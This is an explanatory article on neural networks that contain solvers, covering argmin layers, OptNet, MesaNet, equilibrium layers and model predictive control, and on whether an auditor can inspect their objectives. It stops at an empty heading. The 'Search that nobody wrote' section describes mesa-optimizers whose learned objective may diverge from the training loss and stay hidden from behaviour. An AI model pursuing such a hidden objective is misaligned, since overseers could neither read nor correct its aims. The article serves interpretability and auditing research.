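# Neural networks with built-in optimizers, and whether their objectives can be inspected

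## What an argmin layer is, and what it would mean to inspect an objective

A neural network with a built-in optimizer contains a solver or search procedure placed there by its designers, so at least part of its output is the solution to an optimization problem. An ordinary network only passes its input through a fixed sequence of operations, whose adjustable numbers (the weights) come from training. The difference matters to people who want to audit AI systems. Some argue that an objective with a known place in the program is easier to inspect than one that a network forms by itself. Others reply that the difficulty only moves into the learned parts that define the objective.

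Chess has examples of both designs. BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, takes a position as input and outputs a preference over moves. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the part of the network that produces this preference plays at grandmaster level on its own, in a single pass through 15 layers. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists Stockfish, an example of the other design, among the classical engines, which use minimax search. Such a program tries out moves and the opponent's best replies, then plays the move with the highest score against those replies. This is also the move with the lowest cost, if cost is defined as the negative of the score.

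The border is less sharp than these two cases suggest. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, used Stockfish 16 to score about 15 billion pairs of position and move, and trained networks to predict the scores. Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. To choose a move, a short program feeds the network each legal move, about 30 in all, and plays the one with the highest predicted score. This is already a search through a very short list under a learned objective. Only a variant trained to imitate Stockfish's choices outputs a move directly. In a tournament between engines, the large network rated 2299 and Stockfish, with 1.5 seconds per position, rated 2935, so the network had absorbed much, but by no means all, of what the search does. Training a model to predict the solutions to similar problems,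 so that no solver has to work each one out, is called amortized optimization (Amos, 2022, *Tutorial on amortized optimization*).

### Argmin, objective, solver

The *objective*, or cost, is a function that gives every candidate answer a number, with lower numbers being better. The *decision variable* is what is being chosen, such as a move, a route or a production schedule. A *constraint* rules out some candidates. The *argmin* is the allowed candidate with the lowest objective value, while the minimum is that value itself. The *solver* is the algorithm that finds the argmin. For example, if the objective is (u − 3)² and u may not exceed 2, the argmin is 2 and the minimum is 1.

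An *argmin layer* puts such a problem inside a network. Gould, Hartley and Campbell (2019), in *Deep Declarative Networks*, write it as

$$y \in \arg\min_{u \in C} f(x, u; \theta)$$

where x is the input from the layer before, u the decision variable, C the set of candidates that satisfy the constraints, θ the learned parameters and y the output. They contrast this "declarative" layer with the usual "imperative" one, in which the designer spells out the function from x to y. The declarative definition fixes which answer counts as right and leaves open how to find it, so an engineer can exchange the solver without touching the objective. *Equilibrium layers*, whose output is a value that a learned function maps to itself, belong to the same family. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (2026) groups both as implicit layers, whose outputs solve an equation or an optimization problem.

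The standard example is OptNet. Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, used quadratic programs, problems of the form

$$\min_z \; \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top Q z + q^\top z \quad \text{subject to} \quad Az = b, \; Gz \le h.$$

Here z is the decision variable. The matrices and vectors Q, q, A, b, G and h can be learned weights, or an earlier layer can compute them, in which case the optimization problem can change with each input. Amos and Kolter's network learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from examples, without being given the rules. The construction is still in use. *Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)* (2026) describes such a layer as making a solver behave like a network layer that takes problem data as input and outputs the solution.

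Such a network has two optimizations. The inner one runs on each input and varies u while holding θ fixed. The outer one is training, which varies θ to reduce a loss that depends on the inner optimization's answer. Gould and colleagues treat the pair as a two-level problem, of a type that Stackelberg studied in the 1930s for games between a leader and a follower. Since θ includes the parameters of f, training shapes the inner objective, but indirectly, through the answers that objective yields.

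Gould and colleagues point out that any ordinary layer can be written in declarative form, with its output defined by an argmin. If a layer computes g(x), its output is the u that minimizes the squared distance between u and g(x). This description is true but adds no information beyond g itself. An objective helps an auditor only where it is simpler than the behaviour it produces, or extends to cases nobody has yet observed.

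### Search that nobody wrote

A network may also learn to search without a designer having built a search into it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of an optimizer, which is a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns a system's mechanism, so behaviour alone does not show whether the system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. One can say that the cap perfectly fulfils the objective of behaving exactly as bottle caps behave, but this is as uninformative as rewriting g(x) as an argmin.

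Stockfish and argmin layers meet the definition by design. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with *learned search*, where training produces the search procedure. They call the training algorithm the base optimizer and a network that contains learned search a *mesa-optimizer*. The objective a mesa-optimizer searches under, its mesa-objective, may differ from the loss its developers chose. Hubinger and colleagues also thought that hard-coding search into a network might make training less likely to produce learned search.

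The mesa-objective would be hard to find in the weights because nobody wrote it down. Training doesn't grade it either. It evaluates only outputs, so it can't distinguish between internal objectives that lead to equally good outputs on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent in a room where pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight act identically. Statisticians would say the objective is not *identifiable*, meaning that more than one objective fits the evidence. Observers who have only the behaviour can't tell the objectives apart either, which is why they turn to the weights.

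The search may not have a separate place in the weights. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that a network with a fixed number of layers has little use for a clean search algorithm. Such an algorithm repeats one step many times, and a network that cannot call the same module twice would need a copy of the step in layer after layer. Compressed heuristics make better use of the space. The post compares the result to a grandmaster with one second to move, who calculates almost nothing and relies on instincts built through years of explicit calculation. If the post is right, an auditor would be looking for an objective spread across many heuristics. The argument is plausible but not conclusive. One commenter objected that networks can pack many functions into the same layer and might have room for the copies, and the post grants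 that recurrent networks, which reuse their layers, could be different.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) partly worked out the internal workings of a recurrent network that had learned to play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they found that the network stores its future moves in particular channels of its internal state. These channels hold a plan, though, rather than the objective that the plan serves.

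Inspecting an objective is also conceptually difficult because goals can be described at different levels of detail, and a probe of the network's internal state has to assume one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask how one would tell an agent that aims to win a tennis match from one that aims to win it by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Their examples may not support so strong a conclusion, since one description of a system can predict better than others that also fit. But the difficulty does mean that "find the objective" is an underspecified instruction when nobody wrote an objective down.

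### Three questions for sorting systems

The term "built-in optimizer" covers very different systems, most of which can be distinguished in three ways. The solver may be hand-written or learned. The objective may be hand-written, learned, or computed for each input by another network. The objective's variables may represent things in the world, or they may have meaning only in a *latent space*, a numerical representation that a network has learned.

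The answers are often mixed. In *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization* (Donti, Amos and Kolter, 2017), a layer schedules electricity generation for the next 24 hours. People wrote the penalties for generating too much or too little, and a neural network supplies a new demand forecast each day. The variables are amounts of electricity.

Planners that work in latent space look equally explicit on paper. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) sets out one that turns the current observation and a picture of the goal into vectors, predicts with a learned *world model* where a sequence of actions would lead, and looks for the sequence that minimizes

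$$\| \hat z_T - z_g \|^2,$$

the squared distance between the predicted final vector and the goal vector. The formula is written and takes one line. The actions mean something in the world. The distance, however, is between learned vectors, and what counts as near depends on how the network encodes what it sees.

MesaNet is further still from anything a person could name. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models of up to a billion parameters whose layers solve a small regression problem at every word fragment of the text. From the text so far, a layer computes pairs of vectors, called keys and values, and finds the matrix Φ that best maps the one to the other:

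$$\min_{\Phi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t'} \zeta_{t'} \| v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi \Lambda \Phi^\top).$$

The factors ζ reduce the weight of older text, and the last term keeps Φ small. Despite its name, this layer is not a mesa-optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, because its designers wrote both the form of the objective and the solver (conjugate gradient, a standard method for linear equations). Training determines what the keys and values represent.

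| System | Solver | Objective | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator scheduling, Donti and colleagues | written | penalties written, forecast computed for each input | electricity per hour |
| Small Sudoku, Amos and Kolter | written | learned, constraints included | entries of the puzzle |
| Stockfish 16, as Ruoss and colleagues describe it | written | learned evaluation of positions | moves on a board |
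| Latent planner, *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* | written | formula written, the space it measures learned | actions in the world, cost in latent space |
| MesaNet, von Oswald and colleagues | written | form written, data computed for each input | latent |
| Sokoban network, Taufeeque and colleagues | learned | learned, if there is one | moves on a grid, held in internal channels |

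### The layer's objective and the system's

Even when everything works as intended, a layer can minimize something different from what the whole system tends to bring about. The electricity scheduler's layer, for example, minimizes expected penalties under the *forecast* demand. Donti and colleagues trained one forecasting network for accuracy and another to reduce the penalties that its schedules incurred under *actual* demand. The second network had the larger forecast error, but its schedules did 38.6% better on the actual penalties, which are what the operator cares about.

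Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, uses a choice between two roads to explain why this can happen. One road always costs 1, so the choice depends only on whether the other costs more or less than 1. A forecast that fits the data worse overall may still correctly predict where the other road's cost crosses 1.

An auditor can't treat the layer's "demand" input simply as an estimate of demand, because training has also adjusted it to produce cheaper schedules. *DFF* (2025) warns that forecasts trained this way can lose their physical meaning, and mentions shifts by a constant factor. Training doesn't correct such a shift because it leaves the decisions unchanged. For example, if the predicted cost of every road doubles, the same road is still the cheapest.

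### Four tests of an auditable objective

"Inspecting an objective" can therefore mean several things. The four tests below are a working division of the question and not an established standard.

An objective is *locatable* if one can point to the part of the system that contains it, such as a line of code, a set of weights, or the output of a module. It is *readable* if one can say what outcomes it favours. It is *binding* if one can predict the system's behaviour from it. It is *complete* if one can rule out a second objective elsewhere in the system.

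An objective can have some of these properties without the others. The latent planner's cost is easy to locate, but reading it requires knowing which scenes the encoder places close together. A solver can also faithfully minimize a function that nobody understands, which would make the objective binding but unreadable. Even a simple hand-written cost is a poor guide to behavior if the solver stops early or the world model is wrong about where actions lead. Completeness concerns everything outside the optimizer. In the electricity scheduler, that includes the forecasting network, which has learned to bias its forecasts in ways that improve the schedule.

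Lipton (2016) already draws part of this distinction in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which separates transparency of the algorithm from transparency of the parts. The first concerns whether one can prove that the training procedure converges, and to a unique solution. The same question applies to an inner solver, and MesaNet's regression problem does have a unique solution. Transparency of the parts, which Lipton calls decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A guarantee about the solver helps with the binding test, but it doesn't explain the parts, and readability depends on them. Lipton notes that even the weights of a linear model can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may change sign depending on whether the model also includes age.

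None of these corresponds closely to completeness. The nearest is what Lipton calls simulatability, a person's ability to step through the entire model in reasonable time. Even a linear model or decision tree is not simulatable if it is large enough.

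## How optimization layers and equilibrium layers work

An argmin layer needs a solver to find the minimum for each input, and a second calculation to find how that minimum would move if the layer's parameters changed. Gradient descent needs the second calculation because it adjusts each parameter according to how a small change in it affects the loss. The chain rule gives that effect directly for an ordinary layer, but an argmin layer has no formula for its output, so the derivative has to come from the conditions that define the minimum.

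### The quadratic program and its derivative

In OptNet, the layer minimizes ½zᵀQz + qᵀz subject to Az = b and Gz ≤ h. Amos and Kolter require Q to be positive semidefinite, which means that the objective never curves downward in any direction and every local minimum is a global one. A solution has to satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These attach a number, the multiplier, to every constraint (ν for the equalities, λ for the inequalities):

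$$Qz + q + A^\top \nu + G^\top \lambda = 0, \qquad Az = b, \qquad \lambda_i (Gz - h)_i = 0 \;\text{ for each } i,$$

together with Gz ≤ h and λ ≥ 0. In the first equation the slope of the objective and the push of the constraints cancel. The third means that an inequality either binds, so that z sits exactly on the limit, or has a multiplier of zero and no influence on the answer.

Amos and Kolter find the solution with a primal-dual interior-point method. It introduces slack variables, s = h − Gz, which measure how much room each inequality leaves. Imposing λs = 0 at once would be awkward, so the method starts with a positive product and drives it towards zero. At each step it solves linear equations to correct z, s and the multipliers together.

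A problem with one variable shows all of this. Minimize z²/2 − pz subject to z ≤ h. Without the limit, the answer would be z = p. The KKT conditions are

$$z - p + \lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda (z - h) = 0.$$

With p = 3 and h = 2, the limit rules out 3, so z = 2 and λ = 1. Holding the product λs at 1, then 0.1, then 0.01 gives z = 1.38, 1.91 and 1.99, which approach 2 from inside the allowed region. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the minimum cost would fall if someone relaxed the limit.

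For the derivative, let p and h change by small amounts dp and dh, and differentiate both conditions:

$$dz - dp + d\lambda = 0, \qquad \lambda (dz - dh) + (z - h)\, d\lambda = 0.$$

Since λ = 1 and z − h = 0, the second equation gives dz = dh. The output changes one for one with the limit h and does not respond to p, which affects only the multiplier λ. If h = 5 instead, the limit no longer binds, so z = 3 and λ = 0. The second equation becomes −2dλ = 0, so dλ = 0 and the first equation becomes dz = dp. The output then responds only to p.

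Suppose that during training the layer returns 2 when the correct output is 2.5. Gradient descent would raise h and leave p alone, because p has no effect on the loss while the limit binds. A layer with p = 300 would also return 2. Part of a learned objective can therefore keep whatever value it had when the constraint started to bind, and an auditor would be wrong to read p as a preference that training instilled.

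If p and h are equal, λ and z − h are both zero, and the second equation reduces to 0 = 0. No derivative exists there because the output, which is the smaller of p and h, has a kink at that point, like the kinks in the activation functions of ordinary networks. Amos and Kolter prove that such points form a set of measure zero if Q is positive definite and the equality constraints are independent, so training will practically never reach one.

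With many variables, the same differentiation works line by line. If only q and h change, it gives

$$Q\,dz + A^\top d\nu + G^\top d\lambda = -dq, \qquad A\,dz = 0, \qquad \lambda_i (G\,dz - dh)_i + (Gz - h)_i\, d\lambda_i = 0 \;\text{ for each } i.$$

Changes in Q, A, b and G add further terms of the same kind. The equations are linear in dz, dλ and dν, so a single matrix can hold all their coefficients. Training needs only the gradients of the loss ℓ, so there is no need to compute every derivative separately. Amos and Kolter start from the vector ∂ℓ/∂z, which contains the effect of each output on the loss. They solve one linear system, with the transpose of the matrix on the left and this vector on the right. The solution has three blocks, d_z, d_λ and d_ν, from which short formulas give each gradient. For example, the gradient for q is −d_z, and the gradient for each limit in h is its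 multiplier times the matching entry of d_λ. A limit that does not bind has a multiplier of zero, so its gradient is also zero.

The backward pass adds almost no computation. The slowest part of solving a linear system is factorizing its matrix, which takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's size, and the interior-point method has already factorized essentially the same matrix while finding the solution. Amos and Kolter also wrote a solver that handles many small problems at once on a graphics processor. For 128 problems with 100 variables and 100 inequalities each, it took 0.18 seconds on average, against 4.7 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi on an ordinary processor.

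An objective can be hard to learn even when its gradient is available. Amos and Kolter trained OptNet layers to denoise signals that were constant except for occasional jumps. The standard method, total variation denoising, finds a signal close to the noisy one while penalizing differences between neighbouring points, and it had a test error of 16.5. An OptNet layer that learned the penalty from a random start had an error of 53.3, compared with 29.8 for an ordinary network, although the matrix it learned resembled the usual differences between neighbours. When the layer started from the total variation penalty and training adjusted it, the error was 14.4, the lowest of the four. Amos and Kolter attribute the poor result from the random start mostly to a penalty that had grown too strong. They also warn that such layers generally need more tuning, partly because many parameter changes, such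 as multiplying a constraint and its limit by the same positive number, don't affect the answer.

### From quadratic to convex programs

Many useful objectives are convex but not quadratic, for instance those with exponentials or logarithms. Agrawal and colleagues extended argmin layers to a large class of these in 2019. Katyal (2024), in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures*, describes the method, which begins with a restricted language for writing the problem. Its rules, known as disciplined convex programming, allow only combinations of functions that are certain to be convex. Software then rewrites the problem as a cone program,

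$$\min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ax + s = b, \; s \in K.$$

K is a convex cone, a convex set that contains every positive multiple of each of its members. For example, if K is the set of non-negative numbers, the condition becomes Ax ≤ b. Other cones can express curved constraints.

In the one-variable example, the conversion adds a variable t, requires t to be at least z²/2, and minimizes t − pz. The answer stays the same, but the objective is now linear and the quadratic term is in the constraints. It is therefore easier to see what such a layer favours by reading the problem as its designer wrote it, before the conversion, and by reading the constraints as carefully as the objective.

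To find the derivative, Katyal treats the whole solver as a function from the data (A, b, c) to the solution and splits it into three steps. The first puts the data into one matrix, the second solves a set of equations that uses this matrix to combine all the optimality conditions, and the third converts the result into the solution of the cone program. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of the three steps. The derivative of the middle step requires solving a large linear system. An iterative method can do this using only matrix-vector products, so the computer never has to store or invert that system's full matrix. According to Katyal, this works for problems with millions of variables.

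Solving the optimization problem still takes the most time. Interior-point methods take time proportional to the cube of the number of variables in the worst case, so a problem ten times as large can take a thousand times as long. Amos and Kolter put the practical limit for OptNet, their own method, below about 1,000 variables, and much lower for real-time use. Butler and Kwon (2021), in *Efficient differentiable quadratic programming layers*, consider OptNet practical below 100 variables and possibly intractable above that.

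Butler and Kwon instead use the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which splits the problem into two easy steps. The first minimizes the quadratic objective under the equality constraints alone, with a penalty for moving away from the current answer. The second clips the result to the allowed range, and a running correction adds up the differences between the two steps' results. For the example with p = 3 and h = 2, starting from zero with a penalty weight of 1, the clipped answer is 1.5 at first, then stays at 2, while the correction rises to 0.25, then 0.63, and approaches the multiplier, 1. Butler and Kwon found their layer about ten times faster than OptNet on problems with 100 to 1,000 variables, with equally good solutions.

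Once ADMM has converged, another round of its steps changes nothing, so the solution is a fixed point of the procedure. For the backward pass, Butler and Kwon differentiate this fixed-point equation instead of the KKT conditions, which reduces the linear system to about a third of the size.

### Least squares inside a language model

Solving constrained problems of this size is far too slow for a language model, which has to run every layer for every fragment of text. The MesaNet layer, designed by von Oswald and colleagues, solves an easier problem, an unconstrained least-squares fit of the matrix Φ to keys and values. It also computes a third vector, the query, from the current fragment, and outputs the result of applying Φ to it.

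In one dimension, suppose the text so far has produced two pairs, key 1 with value 2 and key 2 with value 4. Plain least squares gives Φ = 2. With a penalty of 0.25 on large Φ and both pairs weighted equally, Φ is 10/5.25, or about 1.90, so a query of 3 produces 5.71. The layer has in effect learned from two examples to double its input, without any change to its trained weights.

In the full layer, the solution has a closed form,

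$$\hat\Phi_t q_t = G_t (H_t + \Lambda)^{-1} q_t,$$

where H sums the products of keys with keys, G sums the products of values with keys, and Λ sets the strength of the penalty. (This G is not OptNet's constraint matrix.) Both sums are running totals. At every fragment the layer fades them a little and adds the newest pair, so it never has to store the earlier text. The solver's only task is to find the vector q* that satisfies (H + Λ)q* = q. It uses conjugate gradient, which improves an initial guess step by step. With zero steps, q* is just q and the layer turns into an existing type called gated linear attention. In most experiments von Oswald and colleagues ran 30 steps. A rule that stops once the error is small enough did equally well with about nine on average.

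Von Oswald and colleagues compared models with roughly a billion parameters, trained on the same 50 billion fragments of text and identical apart from this layer. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next fragment, so lower is better. MesaNet and a standard transformer both averaged 13.79 over six collections of text, but MesaNet predicted better early in a text, up to somewhat beyond 512 fragments, and the transformer predicted better later. On tests that require finding a fact in the preceding text, MesaNet scored 41.8% and the transformer 52.3%. They explain that a transformer keeps all the earlier text and can look up whatever a later question needs, whereas a layer with fixed memory has to select what to keep before the question appears. MesaNet did better at unscrambling words after 100 examples, scoring 10.1% against the transformer's 7.0%. It needs more arithmetic than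 other layers with fixed memory, roughly in proportion to the number of solver steps.

MesaNet is therefore a working language model with many argmin layers, whose objectives are stated in the paper. By the tests for an auditable objective, each one is easy to locate. Each is also binding for its own layer, because the least-squares problem has exactly one solution and the solver gets close to it. But we can learn almost nothing from these objectives about any goals of the model as a whole.

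One reason is that the equation is the same in every MesaNet. Suppose someone trained two of them, one on medical advice and the other on the scripts of fraudulent salespeople. Both would minimize the same sum of squares, and they would differ only in their learned weights, including those that turn text into keys, values and queries. The shared equation therefore can't account for any difference in their aims.

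The largest model also has many regressions to inspect. Each of its 28 blocks has 12 heads, units that work in parallel, so it solves 336 least-squares problems for every fragment of text. Von Oswald and colleagues found that these problems differ widely. In almost every layer, one or two heads face a problem that gets harder to solve as the text grows, while the difficulty stays low and constant for the others. The heads that need more steps often forget nothing. This helps show where the model keeps its long-term memory, but it describes the model's mechanism, not its aims. The ordinary layers between the regression layers also transform the results in ways no written objective describes.

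Von Oswald and colleagues say that training determines which optimization problems the network has to solve. The training loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, but the least-squares formula does not include that goal. A layer that fits keys to values perfectly could be part of a model that informs its readers or one that misleads them.

### Equilibrium layers

The output of an equilibrium layer is a value z* that satisfies

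$$z^* = f(z^*, x),$$

where f is a learned function and x the input. An ordinary deep network sends its data through many layers with different weights. An equilibrium layer applies one function again and again until the result stops changing, as if the network had infinitely many identical layers. Simple repetition is the most basic solver, and there are faster methods that use several earlier steps to predict where the sequence is heading.

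Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicitly Defined Layers in Neural Networks*, show that argmin layers and equilibrium layers can use the same derivative. Both define the output z through an equation F(x, z) = 0. For a quadratic program, F is the list of KKT conditions, and z includes the multipliers. For an equilibrium layer, F is z − f(z, x). The implicit function theorem says that if the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to z is invertible at the solution, then z is a differentiable function of x nearby, and its derivative is

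$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

The kink at p = h is a case where the matrix is not invertible. Applied to the parameters θ of an equilibrium layer, the theorem gives

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial \theta} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

A simple example is f(z) = wz + x, where w is a single number. The fixed point is z* = x/(1 − w), so w = 0.5 and x = 1 give z* = 2. If z is held at this value, the derivative of f with respect to w is z* = 2. But the output feeds back into f, which multiplies the effect by 1/(1 − w) = 2, so the full derivative of z* with respect to w is 4. This calculation uses only the solution, not the steps that led to it, which is why training an equilibrium layer takes little memory.

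As w approaches 1, the factor 1/(1 − w) grows without bound, and training can become unstable. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models*, studied why this does not happen in linear equilibrium models, where f(z, x) = Γ₁x + Γ₂z. They proved that the quantity

$$(I - \Gamma_2)(I - \Gamma_2)^\top + \Gamma_1 \Gamma_1^\top$$

stays constant if training proceeds in infinitely small steps. Since the error also keeps falling, I − Γ₂ can't collapse to a matrix without an inverse. With steps that are small but finite, training still converges to the best linear prediction from any start at which the inverse exists. These guarantees do not carry over in full to practical models, which are nonlinear. For one nonlinear type, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove convergence under conditions that include a start close enough to the target.

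To save time, engineers often replace the inverse with the first few terms of the series I + J + J² + …, where J is ∂f/∂z. Using more terms can make training worse. Dandapanthula and Ramdas construct a linear example in which adding the second term stops training from ever reaching zero error, even when the solver finds the fixed point exactly.

Reversible equilibrium models avoid the approximation. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, keep two copies of the state, y and z, and update them in turn:

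$$y_{n+1} = (1 - \beta) y_n + \beta f(z_n, x), \qquad z_{n+1} = (1 - \beta) z_n + \beta f(y_{n+1}, x).$$

Given the new pair, one can solve these equations for the old pair. The backward pass can therefore retrace the whole calculation from its last step, without having stored it, and obtain its exact gradient. Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out that this is the gradient of the finite calculation, not of the ideal fixed point. If the solver stops after eight steps, training adjusts the network based on the result of those eight steps.

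In small-scale tests, reversible models matched or outperformed larger models. On a benchmark of Wikipedia articles, the reversible model reached a perplexity of 23.2 with 94 million parameters and 12 evaluations of f. The original equilibrium model reached 24.0 with 98 million parameters and 30 evaluations, and an 18-layer transformer reached 24.1 with 110 million parameters. In classifying small images, a reversible model with 5 million parameters matched the 93.8% accuracy of a conventional network with 40 million.

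Speed is still a weakness of equilibrium models. Earlier ones ran 2.5 to 3 times slower than ordinary networks, according to *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, and McCallum and colleagues concede that theirs can also be slower than a comparable ordinary network. A general f may also have no fixed point, or more than one. If f is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed factor, it has exactly one. The model in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* is designed so that f is a contraction, and it runs up to 4.75 times faster than the model it modifies, with slightly lower accuracy.

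### When a fixed point minimizes something

An argmin layer has an objective by definition. An equilibrium layer has only the equation z = f(z, x), and the fact that it settles to a solution does not by itself show that it is minimizing something.

The ball in the bowl has an energy E(z) and rests where the gradient of E is zero. An equilibrium layer works the same way only if its residual z − f(z) is the gradient of some energy. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth energy, so the derivative of ∂E/∂z₁ with respect to z₂ must equal the derivative of ∂E/∂z₂ with respect to z₁. The residual's matrix of derivatives, I − J, must therefore be symmetric, which requires the Jacobian J of f to be symmetric. This means z₂ must influence z₁ with the same strength and sign as z₁ influences z₂. Conversely, if f is smooth and J is symmetric everywhere, the energy exists and can be constructed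 by integrating the residual along a path.

Consider f(z) = Wz + x with

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad x = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

A fixed point has to satisfy z₁ = 1 − 0.5z₂ and z₂ = 0.5z₁, so z* = (0.8, 0.4). Applying f repeatedly from (0, 0) gives (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.75, 0.5), (0.75, 0.375) and so on. These points spiral in toward z*, halving their distance from it at every step, so the layer works.

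But it has no energy in this sense. The residual is (z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 1, z₂ − 0.5z₁). The first component has a slope of 0.5 in z₂, and the second has a slope of −0.5 in z₁. If the residual were the gradient of an energy, that energy would fall by one unit on an anticlockwise trip around the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), which is impossible because the trip ends where it began. For example, z₁ could be prey and z₂ predators. More prey supports more predators, while more predators leave fewer prey. The two populations can settle at steady levels without minimizing a common cost.

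One can still write down a function whose minimum is at the fixed point, namely the squared size of the residual. Half of it, in this example, comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|z - f(z)\|^2 = 0.625 \left[ (z_1 - 0.8)^2 + (z_2 - 0.4)^2 \right],$$

which is just the squared distance from the answer, multiplied by a constant. Every equilibrium layer minimizes its own squared residual in this way, whatever it computes. As with an ordinary layer rewritten as an argmin, the description is correct and gives an auditor nothing to read beyond f itself.

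Now change the sign of one entry, so that W is symmetric:

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

With the same x, the fixed point moves to (4/3, 2/3), and the residual is the gradient of

$$E(z) = \tfrac{1}{2} z_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} z_2^2 - 0.5\, z_1 z_2 - z_1.$$

This energy can be read term by term. The squares keep both values small, the product favours values with the same sign, and the last term favours a large z₁. An auditor who knew what z₁ and z₂ represented would learn something from these terms.

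A symmetric Jacobian doesn't guarantee that the fixed point is a minimum of the energy. In one dimension the Jacobian is a single number, so it is symmetric, but f(z) = 2z + x has the energy −z²/2 − xz, and its fixed point, z = −x, is a maximum. In the linear case, the fixed point is a minimum if all eigenvalues of W are below 1. In the symmetric example, they are 0.5 and −0.5.

The result of the symmetry test also depends on how the equation is written. Practical layers usually apply a nonlinear function σ to each entry, as in z = σ(Wz + x). This generally makes the Jacobian of z − f(z) asymmetric, even if W is symmetric. But if σ has an inverse, the same fixed points satisfy σ⁻¹(z) − Wz − x = 0, and for symmetric W the left-hand side is the gradient of an energy. John Hopfield used an energy of this kind for his networks in 1984. So if z − f(z) fails the test, that form of the equation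 has no energy, but a rearranged form might.

Some designs settle the matter in advance. In optimization-induced equilibrium networks, the structure of the layer ensures that the fixed point solves a convex optimization problem with an explicit objective. Monotone equilibrium networks sound similar but guarantee something else. As *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* explains, their design ensures that a fixed point exists. These networks have the form z = σ(Wz + Ux + b), where U and b are further learned parameters, and the condition behind the guarantee applies only to the linear part, I − W. It must satisfy

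$$v^\top (I - W)\, v \ge m \|v\|^2$$

for every vector v and some positive m. W does not have to be symmetric. In a layer without σ, the difference between two fixed points would be a vector v that makes the left side zero and the right side positive, so there can be only one. The predator-prey example is such a layer and meets the condition with m = 1, because its W turns every vector by a right angle and so contributes nothing to the left side. It has a unique fixed point, and its residual is still not the gradient of any energy. An auditor who wants to know whether an equilibrium layer has an objective has to look at the structure of its weights, because a guarantee that the solver will find a unique answer does not settle it.

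## How planners with explicit objectives work

A planner has an objective because it chooses actions by comparing their costs. It is an argmin layer whose decision variable is a sequence of actions. To compute the cost of a sequence, it needs a world model that predicts the state each action leads to. Yann LeCun describes such a model as "state, action, next state" in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). Given this model and a target state, an optimization procedure can find actions that should lead there.

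### Planning as an argmin

In symbols, the planner solves

$$\min_{u_1, \dots, u_T} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t(x_t, u_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t).$$

Here x is the state, u is the action, C is the cost of a step, f is the world model, and T is the number of steps the planner looks ahead (the horizon). The first state is the current one. For each candidate sequence of actions, the planner applies f repeatedly to predict the states that would follow (a rollout) and adds up their costs. It keeps the sequence with the lowest total.

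In *model predictive control* (MPC), the system carries out only the first action of the best sequence. It then observes the new state and plans again from there. *Imperative MPC* (2025), which uses the method to control a drone's orientation, notes that MPC dominates many industrial applications.

Suppose a cart stands 10 metres from a mark. Each move adds a penalty equal to the square of its length plus the square of the distance that remains afterwards, and the planner minimises the total penalty over the next two moves. Working backwards, the best second move covers half of whatever distance remains. Given that, the best first move covers 60% of the distance. The plan is therefore to move 6 metres and then 2, with a predicted total penalty of 36 + 16 + 4 + 4 = 60.

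This plan ends 2 metres short of the mark. Every later plan also stops short, since each covers only 80% of the remaining distance. But the cart never completes a plan. It moves 6 metres, plans again from 4 metres away, moves 2.4 metres, and so on, getting arbitrarily close to the mark. Someone who knew the objective but not the replanning rule would wrongly predict that the cart stops 2 metres short.

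Replanning also makes up for some errors in the world model, because each new plan starts from the cart's actual position, even though the model itself stays wrong. If the wheels slip and the cart covers only half of each move, it will be 7 metres from the mark after the first move instead of 4. The rest of the old plan would bring it to 6 metres from the mark. A new plan made at 7 metres starts with a move of 4.2 metres. The cart covers half of that and ends up 4.9 metres from the mark.

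### Differentiable MPC

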